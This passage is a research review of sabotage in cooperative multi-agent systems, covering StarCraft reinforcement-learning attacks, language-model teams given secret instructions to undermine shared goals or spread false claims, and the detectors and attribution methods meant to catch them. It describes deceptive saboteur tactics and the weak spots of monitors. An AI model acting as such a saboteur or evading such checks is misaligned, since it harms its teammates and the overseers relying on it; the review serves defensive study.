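An early result comes from Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their team fought battles in *StarCraft II* with two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. It had learned to cooperate through QMIX, a common method for training on a shared reward, and could earn at most 20 points per battle. The researchers took control of one Stalker and played 500 battles with each way of choosing its actions:

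| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action its own network rated lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The team lost 8.9 points when one member acted randomly and 10.6 when that member was a trained saboteur. Most of the saboteur's damage therefore came from the loss of a useful teammate rather than from its hostility. The replays fit this explanation. The Stalker that took its lowest-rated actions walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there even after its team had lost. The trained saboteur also hid at first, then walked into enemy fire once its teammates were nearly beaten. Sometimes it lured teammates away.

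When one Stalker hides, its four teammates fight five enemies. Under Lanchester's square law, a rule of thumb for ranged combat, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so the team's strength is 16 against the enemy's 25. That gap could plausibly turn near-certain victory into near-certain defeat. The damage also looks greater in the win rate than in the reward, because a team that destroys some of the enemy before losing still earns some reward.

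When Lin and colleagues only distorted what the Stalker observed, the team lost 10.62 points, almost exactly as much as when they controlled it directly. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets one Stalker in the same five-unit battle, and reports larger drops in reward and wins than a range of earlier methods caused.

### Misleading the other members

A hostile member could hurt a team more than a missing one if it also disrupts what the others do. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a hint of this. Ten trained Marines beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time. But when the researchers interfered with the actions of a trained team of eleven, it won only sometimes against eleven opponents. The comparison is rough because only the smaller team had learned to fight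 as ten.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. They trained a single saboteur alongside frozen teammates, rewarding it both for lowering the team's result and for moving each teammate towards an action that would be harmful in combination with the others' actions. It had no access to its teammates' networks, and after training it acted only on its own observations.

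In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the saboteur's movements split its team into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The first group faced the full enemy force and died before the second could help. The Marines also spread their shots over several targets instead of destroying one enemy at a time. The saboteur's teammates were following their trained policies, but those policies worked only if everyone arrived together.

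The researchers compared their method with four earlier ones in six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents jointly move one simulated robot body. Their method did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tests. They then tested it on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place, with ten trials per method. Under the earlier methods, the saboteur drove away and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under the new method, a single robot left the group and joined the saboteur.

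This damage is small compared with the StarCraft defeats, although Li and colleagues found that it was significantly greater than any earlier method caused. The damage is probably smaller than in StarCraft because a robot can gather with the others without needing anything from the saboteur, whereas the Marines needed each other to survive.

### A few bad steps or several bad members

Lin and colleagues' saboteur misbehaved throughout the battle. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied shorter interference with teams that also used QMIX. The attack changes one agent's action and then, for the next three steps, changes the actions of the teammates that respond most to the first change. It strikes once or twice per battle, for a total of four or eight steps.

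They compared it with random interference and with attacks that target a single agent at a time. The figures are the percentages of battles the team won:

| Battle | Team size | No attack | Random | One agent at a time | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Marines | 3 | 99.2 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| Three Stalkers | 3 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| Two Stalkers, three Zealots | 5 | 98.0 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
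| Eight Marines | 8 | 97.6 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 11.4 |
| One Colossus, three Stalkers, five Zealots | 9 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| Marines, Marauders and a Medivac | 10 | 99.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 10.4 |
| Average | | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |

Lin and colleagues used the same five-unit battle. Their team won 3.4% of battles when one Stalker acted at random throughout, whereas Lee and colleagues' team won 80.4% under occasional random interference. Attacks designed to do damage reduced the win rates to 0% and 54%, respectively. The teams were trained separately, so the comparison is not exact, but the length of the interference seems to matter a great deal, since a unit that makes a few mistakes can go back to fighting, unlike one that hides for the whole battle.

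Wolfpack did more damage than single-agent attacks in five of the six battles, but it involves more than one saboteur and changes more actions. With eight Marines, the researchers' usual setting targets three helpers, so one attack can change 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions, compared with four for a single-agent attack of the same length. The choice of targets also matters. The attack was less severe when the researchers targeted the nearest teammates instead of the ones whose behaviour changed most, so interfering with the members who come to the rescue is evidently worse than interfering with members chosen for their position.

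Weaker attackers may need to target more of the team. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that its main attack kept most of its effect when it targeted at least half the agents.

All these studies rely heavily on StarCraft, where it is hard to recover from a bad start to a fight. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose tasks closer to practical uses: robot hands, swarms of small drones, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. They ran each of 18 tasks under 34 variants of the training settings, with five training runs per variant and 27 tests per run, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

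In some of the tests, they disturbed the actions of one agent by mixing its trained policy π with a disruptive policy π̂:

(1 − ε) π + ε π̂

With ε = 0.2, about one action in five came from the disruptive policy. Episodes in the drone tasks last about 1,600 steps, so roughly 320 actions per episode were disturbed. The disruptive policy acted at random, took the action that looked worst at that moment, or had learned to do damage. Other tests disturbed every agent at once, with ε = 0.1.

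The teams with the best normal scores also scored best under mild disturbance. The more damage a disturbance did, the less a team's normal score predicted its score under that disturbance. A developer who picks the team with the highest normal score therefore gets some protection against small faults, but little against a saboteur that does serious damage.

A team that withstands small disturbances to all its members may still fail when one member behaves very badly. Li and colleagues describe resistance to these two kinds of disturbance as uncorrelated. Their statistical test supports a weaker conclusion, that results for one kind predict results for the other less well than they predict further tests of the same kind. Even so, adding a little noise to every member is a poor substitute for testing with a single saboteur.

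The study also separates a team's score during a disturbance (robustness) from its score after the disturbance ends (resilience). To measure resilience, the researchers start a new episode from the state the disturbance left behind and let every agent follow its trained policy. Some teams did well under constant disturbance but couldn't recover from an unusual starting state, often because they had seen few such states in training. Resilience matters more than robustness for a single act of sabotage, such as dropping a tomato into onion soup.

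### Faulty members in language-model teams

How much damage a fault does may depend on how a language-model team is organised. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports an experiment that introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems, across four kinds of task. In some systems, each agent passes its work to the next. In others, neighbouring agents exchange messages as equals, or one agent directs others that also talk to each other.

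The last arrangement, a hierarchy, lost 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. Agents in a hierarchy can correct one another before the work moves on, which may explain the smaller loss. But only six systems represented the three structures, so other differences between the systems, such as prompts or roles, could account for part of the gap. The faulty agent's position should matter too, since a director that gives bad instructions could mislead everyone below it.

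Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tested teams with random faults instead of a planted saboteur. Some faults stopped agents altogether, and others corrupted what agents passed to their teammates. All the teams used GPT-4.1 mini. On a benchmark that asks for programs with a graphical interface, the percentages of tasks they completed were:

| System | No faults | Agents stop | Outputs corrupted |
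|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 22.6 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 | 63.7 |

MetaGPT gives its agents fixed roles, such as architect, coder and tester, while the other two systems organise their agents to suit the task. All three performed about equally well without faults, but MetaGPT's performance fell far more when something went wrong, probably because no other agent took over a failed role's work. In each system, stopping an agent reduced performance at least as much as corrupting an output. As in Lin and colleagues' battles, much of the harm that might be blamed on bad work comes from missing work.

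Discussion teams seem to be much harder to sabotage. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed how to rank 15 items by survival value after either a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. Each ranking's score was the total number of places its items were from their positions in an expert ranking. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. The other members had only their general knowledge. The saboteur made little difference across different team sizes and mixtures of models.

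Pappu and colleagues suggest that discussion dilutes extreme opinions. Their agents tend to look for compromise, which also holds back a member who knows the right answer. In a separate test with the yacht problem, one agent had all the expert information and the researchers told its teammates so, but the team's error was still 58.6% higher than the expert's own.

A simple calculation suggests that compromise can't be the whole explanation. Suppose three honest members rank an item third and the saboteur ranks it fifteenth. The average is

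(3 × 3 + 15) / 4 = 6

which is three places too low. Averaging would weaken the saboteur's influence but leave a visible error. In the actual experiment, every member gave its own answer after the discussion and the team took a majority vote, so the saboteur had one vote and whatever influence it had gained by talking. The others may largely have ignored it. A ranking that puts the most useful item last is also easy to reject, and a saboteur that argued for a few plausible mistakes might do better.

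If dilution is the explanation, a saboteur should also do the most harm in the smallest teams, but three runs per condition are too few to show whether that happened. The evidence that the saboteur did little damage is stronger than the evidence that dilution was the reason.

### Saboteurs who control the supplies

Nakamura and colleagues studied teams in which some members had more control over the outcome than others. In their simulated hospitals, language-model agents run departments such as surgery and radiology, and a single supplier distributes stock such as anaesthetics. The team earns 1,000 points for each patient who completes treatment, minus one point for every hour it takes. It loses 300 points whenever a department carries out a step without the necessary supplies.

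The researchers gave secret instructions to groups of at least two agents, which could also talk through a private channel. Some groups were to raise their own members' reward. Others were to lower the whole team's reward, whatever it cost them. The table shows the team's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible result, on a scale where 0 is the best outcome and 1 the worst. The ranges cover the different models:

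| Secret instruction | Group includes the supplier | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the group's own reward | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Lower the team's reward at any cost | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

Regret was also 0.04 to 0.09 when no agent had secret instructions. The groups that did the most harm included the supplier and were willing to sacrifice their own reward. When a group with the supplier only wanted to benefit itself, the team did as well as usual. Serious harm therefore depended on both control over supplies and the group's goal.

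Nakamura and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of departments to their narrower range of actions. The scoring rules suggest that a department could still greatly harm an individual patient. Suppose a patient needs three steps and could finish in 20 hours, earning the team 980 points. If a department leaves one step undone, the team receives −500 instead, a loss of 1,480. Completing all three steps without supplies would lower the score by only 900. But patients can move between hospitals with a four-hour delay, so another department may be able to do the missing step, while every hospital depends on the same supplier.

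These experiments had five runs per condition, and none of the runs had a lone saboteur, so they can't show how much the supplier would have achieved alone.

The effect of false information also depended on how the team was connected. In a meeting-scheduling task, the researchers told some agents to spread a false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. When each saboteur made a claim about a different colleague, the claims often failed to convince others in networks where every agent was at most two links from any other and could check with someone nearby. When all the saboteurs repeated the same claim about one colleague, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to their number, but the team's overall result changed less.

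### Why do the losses differ so much?

The results suggest that a saboteur does little damage when the team combines its members' opinions or can inspect and correct their work, but great damage when the others need its contribution and nobody can undo what it has done. This is an inference from experiments that used different tasks, models and scores, and none of them tested it directly.

If n members contribute equally to an average, a saboteur whose answer is wrong by d moves the result by d/n, so adding members reduces the harm. If a task needs every step to succeed, one ruined step makes it fail, however many members do their work correctly. If a checker catches 90% of ruined steps and has them redone successfully, the team fails in only 10% of cases, but this works only when the step can be repeated.

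StarCraft fits this account slightly differently. The other units don't hand work to the Stalker, but four units can't do the work of five, and units that die don't return. The gathering robots lost little because each could reach the meeting point without the saboteur. The hospital results are the most useful evidence because the task and models stayed the same while the saboteurs' roles changed.

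Other explanations remain possible. The game-playing saboteurs practised against their teammates over many episodes, while the language-model saboteurs only received instructions. Practice can't be the main reason for the heaviest losses, though, because a Stalker acting at random reduced wins to 3.4%. Language-model teammates can also reply and revise their decisions during a task, whereas frozen policies can do so only in ways they learned in training. And a team may lose every battle but keep almost half its reward, so percentages from different studies don't measure the same thing.

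A better test would keep the task and the saboteur the same and change one feature of the team at a time. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of comparison in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model teams. Their reason is that changing a team's structure often also changes what agents share, what they may do and who can observe them.

A kitchen game would be a convenient place to test this. One pair of versions would vary whether all the cooks or only the saboteur could reach the plates, and another would vary whether cooks could empty a spoiled pot. Heo and colleagues' four-cook kitchen already has one of these features, since the game discards any incorrect mix. Each version would also need a run with an idle cook in place of the saboteur, to separate active harm from missing work.

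If the explanation is right, the saboteur should do much more damage than the idle cook when nobody can empty the pot, but only a little more when a teammate can. Either cook should hurt the team if it alone can reach the plates. About 50 episodes per version would usually be enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 25% one. It would count against the explanation if a saboteur did just as much harm in a kitchen where the others could reach everything and undo its mistakes.

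## How do teammates notice and trace sabotage, and what does checking cost?

A team that could repair a saboteur's damage still has to notice it in time, and the shared score doesn't show who caused it. Heo and colleagues used their four-cook kitchen to study how language models notice and trace sabotage when the clock keeps running while the cooks talk.

### Three saboteurs in one kitchen

The team made soup from sliced onion and tomato and was scored on how many soups it served in 180 seconds. Player 1 brought onions to the cutting boards and Player 2 brought tomatoes. Player 3 sliced them and filled the pots, and Player 4 cooked and served. All four ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Each player could see the whole map, the chat and a record of everyone's recent actions. A simple program checked for signs of trouble, such as a stalled pot or a stuck player. When it found one, it prompted a player to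 speak without telling that player what was wrong.

In three quarters of the episodes, Player 2 was a saboteur with one of three sets of hidden instructions:

| Saboteur | What it does | How a teammate could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | Agrees in chat to do a job, then does another player's job | Compare its words with its next action |
| Misallocator | Does its own job but also takes over other players' jobs | Compare what everyone is doing with the agreed roles |
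| Disruptor | Keeps to its role and its word, but leaves items on random empty tables | Follow the flow of items over time |

The researchers wanted each saboteur to misbehave about 30% of the time, so that none would stand out just for misbehaving more often. The logged rates were 30% to 32%, compared with 6.5% for a loyal Player 2 that broke the same rules by accident. Complaints could change what the saboteur said but not what it did, so a team could recover only by working around it.

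The kitchens were a cramped shared room, a layout that gave players unequal access to supplies, and a ring where they passed items along. Heo and colleagues combined these three kitchens with four conditions (no saboteur or one of the three saboteurs) and two levels of vigilance. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 720 episodes.

No saboteur had instructions to put a wrong ingredient in a pot, such as a tomato in onion soup. The Reneger had instructions not to misplace useful items, and the Misallocator had instructions to keep items moving towards the correct next station. The Disruptor did harm by causing delays. These kinds of sabotage are slower and less visible than spoiling a pot. A spoiled pot might be easier to trace, since every cook can see the pots and everyone's recent actions, but the study didn't test this.

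### Naming the saboteur is not enough

At the lower level of vigilance, the results for all three maps together were:

| | No saboteur | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of soups | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Step at which a teammate first mentioned a problem (of 250) | – | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| Episodes in which a teammate named Player 2 | – | 90% | 88% | 97% |
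| Named Player 2 and described the problem in one message | – | 61% | 54% | 31% |
| Also said what to do, in the same message | – | 12% | 20% | 13% |

The Disruptor did the most damage, and teammates took the longest to notice it. The same was true when Heo and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 mini with its larger and smaller versions, Gemini 3 Flash or a Qwen3.5 model. In a small pilot with five episodes per map, they also gave the saboteur's instructions to other players. Teammates did not name the Disruptor until step 138 when it was in Player 3's position and step 118 when it was in Player 4's. Heo and colleagues attribute the delay to the team first blaming the cooks who delivered the ingredients.

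The high naming rates are weak evidence that teammates detected sabotage. The prompt required any cook that raised a problem to address one player by name, and Player 2 handled half of the deliveries, so teammates would probably have had reasons to complain to a loyal Player 2 too. The researchers coded the chat only in episodes with a saboteur, so there is no false accusation rate for comparison. Teammates named the Disruptor most often even though they were worst at explaining what it was doing wrong, which suggests that many of these messages were complaints about missing food.

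Teammates found the Reneger easiest to diagnose. One cook wrote, "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes", so the others knew what the pot lacked and any of them could fetch it. In 48.3% of the corrections in Reneger episodes, the speaker changed its own plan instead of giving Player 2 an order. The Misallocator was harder to diagnose because it looked helpful. Its teammates first adjusted their own roles, and it answered criticism with remarks such as "If there's overlap, I'll take care of it."

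With the Disruptor, the cooks could see that a board had no tomato, but the cause was a tomato left on a distant table several steps earlier. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated their request without adding any information.

After a teammate first mentioned the problem, the rate of serving rose clearly in teams with a Reneger, less reliably with a Misallocator and hardly at all with a Disruptor. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the saboteur and diagnosing the problem in the same message, because the cooks have little time for follow-up questions while they work. A simpler explanation is that a name alone directs the request to the one cook that won't comply, while a diagnosis gives the other three something to act on.

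The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but not strong. The three saboteurs differ in other ways, and a Disruptor may be hard to work around even for a team that understands what it is doing. A fairer test compares teams that faced the same saboteur. With a Reneger, teams that named Player 2 averaged 5.9 soups, and those among them that also gave a diagnosis averaged 6.4. The teams that only gave the name must therefore have averaged about

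(0.90 × 5.9 − 0.61 × 6.4) / 0.29 ≈ 4.8

soups, or 1.6 fewer than the teams with a diagnosis. The same calculation gives a difference of only 0.5 soups with a Misallocator and 0.4 with a Disruptor. Individual episodes varied by two to three soups, so chance could easily explain the two smaller differences. A team that is already doing well may also find it easier to describe the kitchen correctly. Removing the diagnosis from some messages before teammates read them would show whether it really causes the recovery.

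### The price of vigilance

The two levels of vigilance differed only in a prompt for the loyal cooks. At the lower level, it told them to point out a bottleneck and ask the cook responsible for that job to deal with it. At the higher level, they had to name the player at fault, describe the problem and give one concrete instruction. The average numbers of soups were:

| | Lower vigilance | Higher vigilance | Change |
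|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | +2.1 |

Only the change with the Reneger could easily be due to chance. Vigilance helped most against the Disruptor, but it reduced the output of teams without a saboteur by 37.5%. In the chat logs, cooks appear to have mistaken ordinary delays for a teammate's failure and sent unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the cook that wrote it and the cook that had to respond.

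At the higher level, teams with a Reneger or a Misallocator made more soup than teams with no saboteur. Heo and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a saboteur ignores corrections and keeps working, whereas a loyal Player 2 stops to deal with each one. If so, much of the loss in output would come from loyal cooks reacting to needless messages, and letting them ignore such messages might reduce it.

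These figures may not cover all three kitchens. The paper describes them as pooled across kitchens, but each comparison has 30 pairs of episodes, and three kitchens with 30 runs each would give 90. The averages at the lower level also differ from the pooled ones in its appendix, with 2.7 soups instead of 4.7 for the Disruptor and 5.0 instead of 6.3 for the Misallocator. The figures may come from a single kitchen or a separate set of runs. The statistical tests leave little doubt that vigilance hurt loyal teams and helped those with a Disruptor, but the loss of three soups may not apply to every kitchen.

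### What outcomes cannot reveal

Heo and colleagues' saboteurs misbehaved often enough for teammates to notice, but a teammate may be capable of serious harm that it hasn't yet done. Sun and Wang (2026) proved in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* that a learner can't always tell from outcomes how dangerous such a teammate is.

In their model, a central learner plans an action for every member of the team. A fixed group of Byzantine members sees the plan and may replace its own part of it. The learner observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but not what the members actually did. Each policy π has a security value W(π), the return it guarantees even if the Byzantine members do their worst. If v* is the highest security value any policy can achieve, the learner's total shortfall over K episodes is

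Σₖ [ v* − W(πₖ) ]

which Sun and Wang call security regret. A learner that is becoming safer should have a smaller and smaller shortfall per episode.

The proof uses two cases that last a single step. In kitchen terms, a cook chooses pot 0 or pot 1, and its teammate either behaves or tries to spoil the soup. The teammate can spoil only one of the pots, and which one depends on the case. The rewards are:

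| | Teammate behaves | Teammate tries to spoil the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, cook uses pot 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case A, cook uses pot 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B, cook uses pot 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B, cook uses pot 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the teammate never sabotages the task, the reward is 1 in every episode of both cases, whichever pot the cook uses. The records are identical, so the learner has no basis for acting differently in the two cases.

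If the cook uses pot 0 with probability p, it guarantees an average reward of p in case A and 1 − p in case B. A cook that knew the safe pot could guarantee 1. The shortfalls are therefore 1 − p and p, which add up to 1 whatever p is. Over 1,000 episodes, the total shortfalls in the two cases add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the sum grows by 1 with every episode. Knowing which teammate is compromised doesn't help either.

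The team in this example never loses a point. The theorem concerns harm a teammate could do, and it doesn't rule out detecting sabotage that has already happened.

A saboteur that holds back is harder to prepare for than one that does its worst in every episode, because constant attacks produce outcomes that contain the information the learner needs. Sun and Wang give a method for learning to be secure against constant attacks. Its total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes increase it only about tenfold, and the average per episode approaches zero. The method relies on a planning step that they don't show how to compute efficiently.

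The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner that has other sources of information. In the example, the learner could find out which pot is exposed from the rules of the kitchen, or by trying out the sabotage in a simulator, as Li and Dennis did to measure adversarial power. Watching the teammate's actual actions wouldn't be enough, because the teammate never takes the harmful one.

### Tracing a failure afterwards

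Once a team has failed, an investigator can search its log for the cause. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the target of such a search as the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }

Here τ̃ᵢ is the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Suppose a cook leaves a tomato on a distant table at step 40, a teammate finds the board empty at step 60, and the soup is late at step 90. If putting the tomato in the right place would have prevented the delay, and no earlier correction would have, step 40 is the decisive error.

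Researchers often test attribution methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 logs from failed teams of language models, in which experts have marked the responsible agent and step. The logs come from one hand-built system and from many automatically generated teams. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on part of the collection. The table gives the percentages of correct answers from both studies:

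| Method | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Simple prompt with the whole log, a 2025 method | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt only | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

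Liao and colleagues' method starts from the visible failure and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. It also looks for loops where agents repeated themselves, then picks at most four candidate steps and asks a language model which one, if corrected, would have saved the run. Using the older GPT-4o, the method found the step about as well as newer models given only a prompt. Small differences between the rows mean little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the hand-built system are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, where each log accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

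These methods are much better than the early ones, but they still miss the decisive step in about half of the logs from generated teams and two thirds of those from the hand-built system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) attributes the difficulty to long and noisy chains of cause and effect. An agent can carry on after a failure and produce a wrong result much later, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails.

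As in the kitchen, finding the agent is easier than finding the step. A developer needs to know the step to repair the work, but may need only the agent's name to replace a saboteur. Even so, Opus 5 would have picked the wrong agent in 18% of the hand-built system's failures.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for information that models hold internally but don't use in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models as the models read the logs. With one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompting found the right step in 11% to 14% of the logs from generated teams, worse than random choice. The classifier found it in 47.6%. The researchers conclude that the model had the information but didn't express it. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures, which the prompts didn't include, so training may account for part of the gap.

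Accuracy also depends on where the failures come from. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple method that compares the wording of the steps within each log. It found the exact step for 90.9% of errors that researchers had planted, but for only 27.1% of natural failures in another collection. The planted errors were easier to trace partly because their logs had an average of 6 steps to choose from, compared with 27 for the natural failures, and the method had 6,257 of those logs to learn from instead of 218. But planted errors may also leave traces in the wording that a trained method can detect. Nearly all the saboteurs in experiments are planted, so high accuracy in tracing them may not carry over to harm that arises on its own. A real saboteur might also try to hide, which the agents in natural failures had no evident reason to do.

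### Spotting a bad step while the team works

Searching the log comes too late to save the current task, but anomaly detection is meant to flag a bad action as it happens. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detection methods on teams of language models that solved escape-room puzzles. Every subtask had a known answer, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. The dataset contained 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong, and the researchers set aside 20% of the actions for testing.

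The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong action as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best results depended heavily on what the detector had to learn from:

| Information available to the detector | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
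| Labels for 5% of the wrong actions | 0.80 |
| Labels for all the training data | 0.88 |

Among the detectors in the first row, only language models did better than guessing. Those that did scored between 0.54 and 0.60 and cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional methods. This is a poor result for detecting a new kind of sabotage, for which no labelled examples exist yet.

Detectors were also slightly worse at catching the first error in a chain than at catching similar isolated errors. They were better at catching errors in the middle of a chain, where the damage had begun to build up. The hardest errors to catch were bad choices about which puzzle to solve next, with an average AUROC of 0.51, because their effects appear much later. The Disruptor's teammates had the same difficulty, since they saw the empty board long after the tomato had gone to the wrong place.

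A detector with a score of 0.88 can still raise many false alarms. For example, it could flag 80% of wrong actions and 20% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 actions are wrong, as in this benchmark, it flags 160 wrong actions and 160 right ones, so half of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 are wrong, it flags 8 wrong actions and 198 right ones, so only about one alarm in 26 is correct. A team that stopped to discuss every alarm would waste time, much as Heo and colleagues' vigilant cooks did.

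Another method, from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), examines agents' internal activations instead of their messages. It averages the activations of agents known to be behaving normally, then measures how far each agent's current activations are from that average. The method works the same way however the team's members are connected, but it requires access to the models' internals, which users of commercial models usually lack.

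### When does checking pay?

Suppose a team checks for sabotage in every episode. If p is the chance of sabotage, L the loss that checking prevents when sabotage occurs, and c the cost of checking, then checking pays on average when

p × L > c

Heo and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Higher vigilance cost a loyal team 3.0 soups. With a Disruptor the team gained 2.1 soups after paying that cost, so if the cost was the same, vigilance prevented a loss of 5.1. It therefore pays only if

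p > 3.0 / 5.1 ≈ 0.59

or when more than half of all episodes contain a Disruptor. For the Misallocator the threshold is 3.0 / 4.5, or about 67%. Against the Reneger it never pays, because the team did no better with it. Unless sabotage is very common, a team in this kitchen should not use the more demanding prompt all the time.

Checking can be worthwhile even when sabotage is rare if a single act is catastrophic. In Li and Dennis's Explosion kitchen, mixing two chemicals causes an explosion that subtracts 100,000 points. A check that lowered the score by 60 points per episode, the value of three soups, and prevented 80% of explosions would raise the average score if sabotage occurred more than once in about 1,300 episodes. But the check would have to stop the agent before it mixed the chemicals, since nobody can undo the explosion, so a method that needs 77 steps to detect a problem would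 be useless.

A check also saves more soups if the team can use its result in later episodes. Suppose the same Disruptor would stay in the team for another 20 episodes and reduce output from 8.0 to 2.7 soups in each. Finding and replacing it would save 20 × 5.3 = 106 soups. An occasional check that reduces output by 3 soups and succeeds 80% of the time would save more soups than it loses, on average, whenever the chance of having a saboteur is above 3 / (0.8 × 106), or about 3.5%. This assumes that a loyal replacement is available and that the check rarely identifies the wrong cook.

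Checking also takes fewer resources if a lightweight detector decides when to use a more demanding one, as Ma and colleagues suggest. Suppose the lightweight detector uses 1 unit of resources per action and a thorough review uses 100. Reviewing 1,000 actions thoroughly uses 100,000 units. If 10 of them are wrong and the lightweight detector makes errors at the rates above, it passes on 206 actions, and the total is 1,000 + 20,600 = 21,600 units. However, 2 of the 10 wrong actions never reach the review. The review must also be more accurate than the lightweight detector, which rules out a language model that scores 0.60. A replay in a simulator or a human reviewer might be accurate enough.

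Heo and colleagues recommend watching totals in their kitchen, such as the stock of ingredients and the rate of serving, and speaking up only when these drift. Such a monitor could catch a Disruptor without commenting on every delay. It would give no warning about a teammate that has behaved well so far, and by Sun and Wang's result, past outcomes may not show how large L is for such a teammate. L then has to be estimated from the rules of the task, a simulator or a deliberate test.

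## Which training methods limit the harm, and at what price?

Training can prepare a team for sabotage without the constant checking that slows a loyal team down, but the agents may have to work in a slower way that depends less on a partner. Researchers have trained agents to do this by changing either what they maximise or the partners they practise with.

### Charging agents for their exposure

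Li and Dennis subtract adversarial power, the most a teammate could cost an agent with one bad action, from the task reward. From any state s, agent i maximises

Uᵢ(π | s) = Uᵢ,task(π | s) − λ Σₜ power(i, j | sₜ, π)

The sum covers the states the team passes through when everyone follows the trained policies. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to reduce its exposure. In Li and Dennis's small game, the exposed action X is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe action Y is worth 2, so the agent prefers Y once λ exceeds one third.

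The objective has to apply afresh in every state, including states the team reaches only after someone deviates. Suppose it applied only at the start of an episode, and λ was large enough that both cooks worked at their private pots. Their behaviour after a deviation would then affect the objective only through the reward the team could still earn from that point. The more the team could still earn, the less harm the deviation would do, and the lower the power measured at the start. The best plan after a deviation would therefore be to maximise task reward and ignore power, which would send one cook back to the shared pot.

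The calculation allows for only one deviation, after which every cook counts as reliable, so the cooks would begin to depend on each other just after one of them had misbehaved. When the objective instead applies in every state, they have the same reason to limit that dependence after a deviation as before it.

### Bad actions in practice, or a penalty for power

Li and Dennis train agents towards this objective in two ways. One is Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), which picks one agent to learn and one teammate to sabotage the task in each practice episode. At every step, with probability λ, an adversary network replaces the teammate's action with a harmful one. The learning agent learns from experience which situations are dangerous.

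Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) subtracts λ times the teammate's power from the agent's reward at every step, so the agent is penalised for being exposed even if nothing goes wrong. Like measuring power, this requires a resettable simulator and a way to find the teammate's worst action. A network estimates the reward the team would still earn after that action. With full playouts instead of this estimate, training was so slow that the agents earned nothing in the time allowed. Training episodes also start from random states, so the agents practise recovering from situations they would not normally reach.

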